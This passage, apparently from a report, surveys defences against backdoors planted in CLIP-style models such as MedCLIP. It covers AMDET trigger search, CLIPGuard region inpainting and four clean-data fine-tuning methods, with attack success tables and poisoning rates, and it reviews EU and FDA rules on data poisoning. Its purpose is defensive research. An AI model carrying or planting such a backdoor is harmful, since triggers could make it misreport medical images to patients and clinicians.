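AMDET inserts an artificial token at the start of 4,000 ordinary texts and adjusts the token's numbers until the texts' embeddings become alike. It also pushes these embeddings away from those the encoder produces for the same texts without the token, and from those a trusted "anchor" model produces with it. AMDET uses an artificial token because there are far too many combinations of actual words to try.

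This search can succeed on a clean model too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found such a token for OpenAI's official CLIP, which presumably has no planted backdoor. To tell the two cases apart, they make small changes to the token and look at how the loss responds. In a backdoored model the loss usually rises smoothly as the token changes, while in a clean one it varies irregularly.

The evaluation of AMDET covered 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models built on CLIP and the related models LongCLIP and SigLIP. AMDET found 88.9% of the backdoors, with an F1 score of 89.9, and took between five and six minutes per model. If the clean models were split equally among the test groups, AMDET wrongly flagged about 13% of those based on CLIP and LongCLIP and none of those based on SigLIP, but it missed a fifth of the backdoors in SigLIP models.

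None of these models was medical, and AMDET would not look for the backdoors that Jin and colleagues planted, because their triggers are in the images. Word triggers are a smaller worry for zero-shot diagnosis, where the hospital writes the class descriptions itself. They matter more if the model is used to search reports from many sources. AMDET also needs an anchor, which is a trusted model from the same family, but a hospital that already had a trusted copy of MedCLIP could simply use that copy.

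### Painting over suspicious regions

Some hospitals may get a model only as an online service that accepts an image and returns an embedding. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, designed CLIPGuard for this situation. It leaves the model alone and cleans each image in four steps:

1. It divides the image into a grid, covers one cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves.
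2. A separate program outlines the objects or areas within the most sensitive cells.
3. It removes each area in turn and gives it a score, which rises with the movement of the embedding and with the loss of similarity to the texts that had matched best.
4. It paints over areas with a high score, using either the surrounding pixels or an image generator.

On small photographs from ten classes, CLIPGuard reduced the average success rate of four older attacks from 98.4% to 3.2%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0% to 84.0%. With an eight-by-eight grid, CLIPGuard took 0.16 seconds per small image and just under a second per larger one, a delay that a radiology department could easily tolerate.

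The method needs more preparation than the description "fully black-box" suggests, because the cut-off for a sensitive cell depends on the dataset. A bigger problem for X-rays is that CLIPGuard looks for a small area with a large effect on the embedding, and in a chest X-ray that area may well be the disease. It could paint healthy-looking tissue over a nodule, so that the model reports a normal chest. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used only everyday photographs, so nobody knows how often this would happen. A frequency trigger is also spread across the whole X-ray, so there would be no single area to remove.

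### Retraining on clean pairs

A hospital that has the model's weights can try to remove the backdoor. CleanCLIP, from 2023, is the standard method, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe it as breaking the backdoor's connections by fine-tuning on clean data. Its weakness is that clean images don't contain the trigger, so a model can match every clean pair perfectly and still respond to the trigger as before.

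Later methods try to disturb that response more actively. CleanerCLIP makes small changes to the meaning of the texts used for fine-tuning, and Adversarial Backdoor Defense (ABD) trains on images altered in ways that resemble a trigger's effect. PAR, short for "perturb and recover", is another fine-tuning method. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared all four with CLIPGuard on Imagenette, ten easily recognised classes from ImageNet. The figures are attack success rates in percent:

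| Trigger | No defence | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | PAR | ABD | CLIPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 93.2 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 11.6 | 11.4 | 4.1 |
| Transparent overlay | 99.4 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 2.1 | 13.7 | 5.9 |
| Printed object | 99.8 | 62.3 | 32.7 | 42.4 | 19.1 | 4.6 |
| Subtle change, true label kept | 99.9 | 73.8 | 24.7 | 52.2 | 34.1 | 2.1 |

CleanCLIP worked fairly well against a simple patch and poorly against the last two triggers. With the printed object, it also worked less well when more of the training images were poisoned, leaving attack success at 31% when 5% were poisoned and at 62% when 10% were. BadMatch used poisoning rates of 5 to 20%.

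These numbers come from the developers of a competing method. The model they attacked classified only about 58% of ordinary Imagenette images correctly before any defence, whereas OpenAI's best CLIP model reached 76.2% on the full ImageNet test, which has 1,000 classes instead of ten. The poisoning had probably damaged the model badly, or the test differed from its description, so the methods may rank differently on a more accurate model.

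None of the figures for the four fine-tuning methods come from medical images. Hospitals have one advantage, since their archives contain X-rays with radiologists' reports, and an attacker who altered a public model has had no access to those. MedCLIP is also quick enough to train that a hospital that distrusts a downloaded copy could train its own. This would avoid any backdoor added to the copy, but not one already in the public training data.

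### European rules on poisoning

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which manipulates the training data, and model poisoning, which manipulates pretrained components. A manufacturer that builds a product on a downloaded MedCLIP would therefore have to address the possibility of a backdoor, but the article doesn't prescribe a method or an acceptable attack success rate.

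These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Other high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must comply from 2 December 2027.

The details could still change, because the European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal protection. MedTech Europe (2026), the device makers' trade association, had instead argued for a single route through medical device law and regretted that medical technology remained under the high-risk rules. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains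 in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

Whether Article 15 covers a model that a hospital adapts for itself depends on how the hospital uses it. The Act exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research, so an experiment with MedCLIP on archived X-rays would fall outside it. That exemption would not cover using the model to diagnose patients. The Act applies to anyone "putting into service" an AI system (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and its definition of that phrase includes a developer's own use.

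Even then, Article 15 may not apply to the model. A medical device counts as high-risk under the product rules only if an outside body has to assess it, and European device law exempts hospitals from that assessment for many devices they make and use themselves. One condition is that no equivalent device on the market meets the patients' needs. A hospital that supplied its adapted model to others would lose the exemption.

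### American guidance on AI-enabled devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has only draft guidance on the subject. It published the 67-page draft in January 2025 (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The draft covers devices from design to monitoring after sale, and its cybersecurity section lists data poisoning among the threats for manufacturers to consider. FDA guidance consists of recommendations, so even the final version would not bind manufacturers as Article 15 will.

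FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* lists the final version as a lower priority, to be published "as resources permit" in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. It doesn't appear to have come out by early December. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027, so the final version may come out within a year.

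A newer FDA discussion paper, on which the agency asked for comments in August 2026, deals more directly with models built on someone else's work. It raises the possibility that manufacturers of medical devices with generative AI should monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own product. But the paper sets no requirements, as The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses, and MedCLIP is not a generative model.

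US device law may cover a hospital's own diagnostic model even if a doctor makes the final decision. The law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but not software that analyses medical images, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). However, the draft guidance mainly concerns what companies submit to the FDA before they sell a device. A research group that never uses its model on patients has nothing to submit, and in practice the same is true of a hospital that uses its model only internally.

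Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he argues that these models should neither face the rules for commercial devices nor go unregulated. Until Congress acts, hospitals largely decide for themselves whether to test an adapted model for backdoors.
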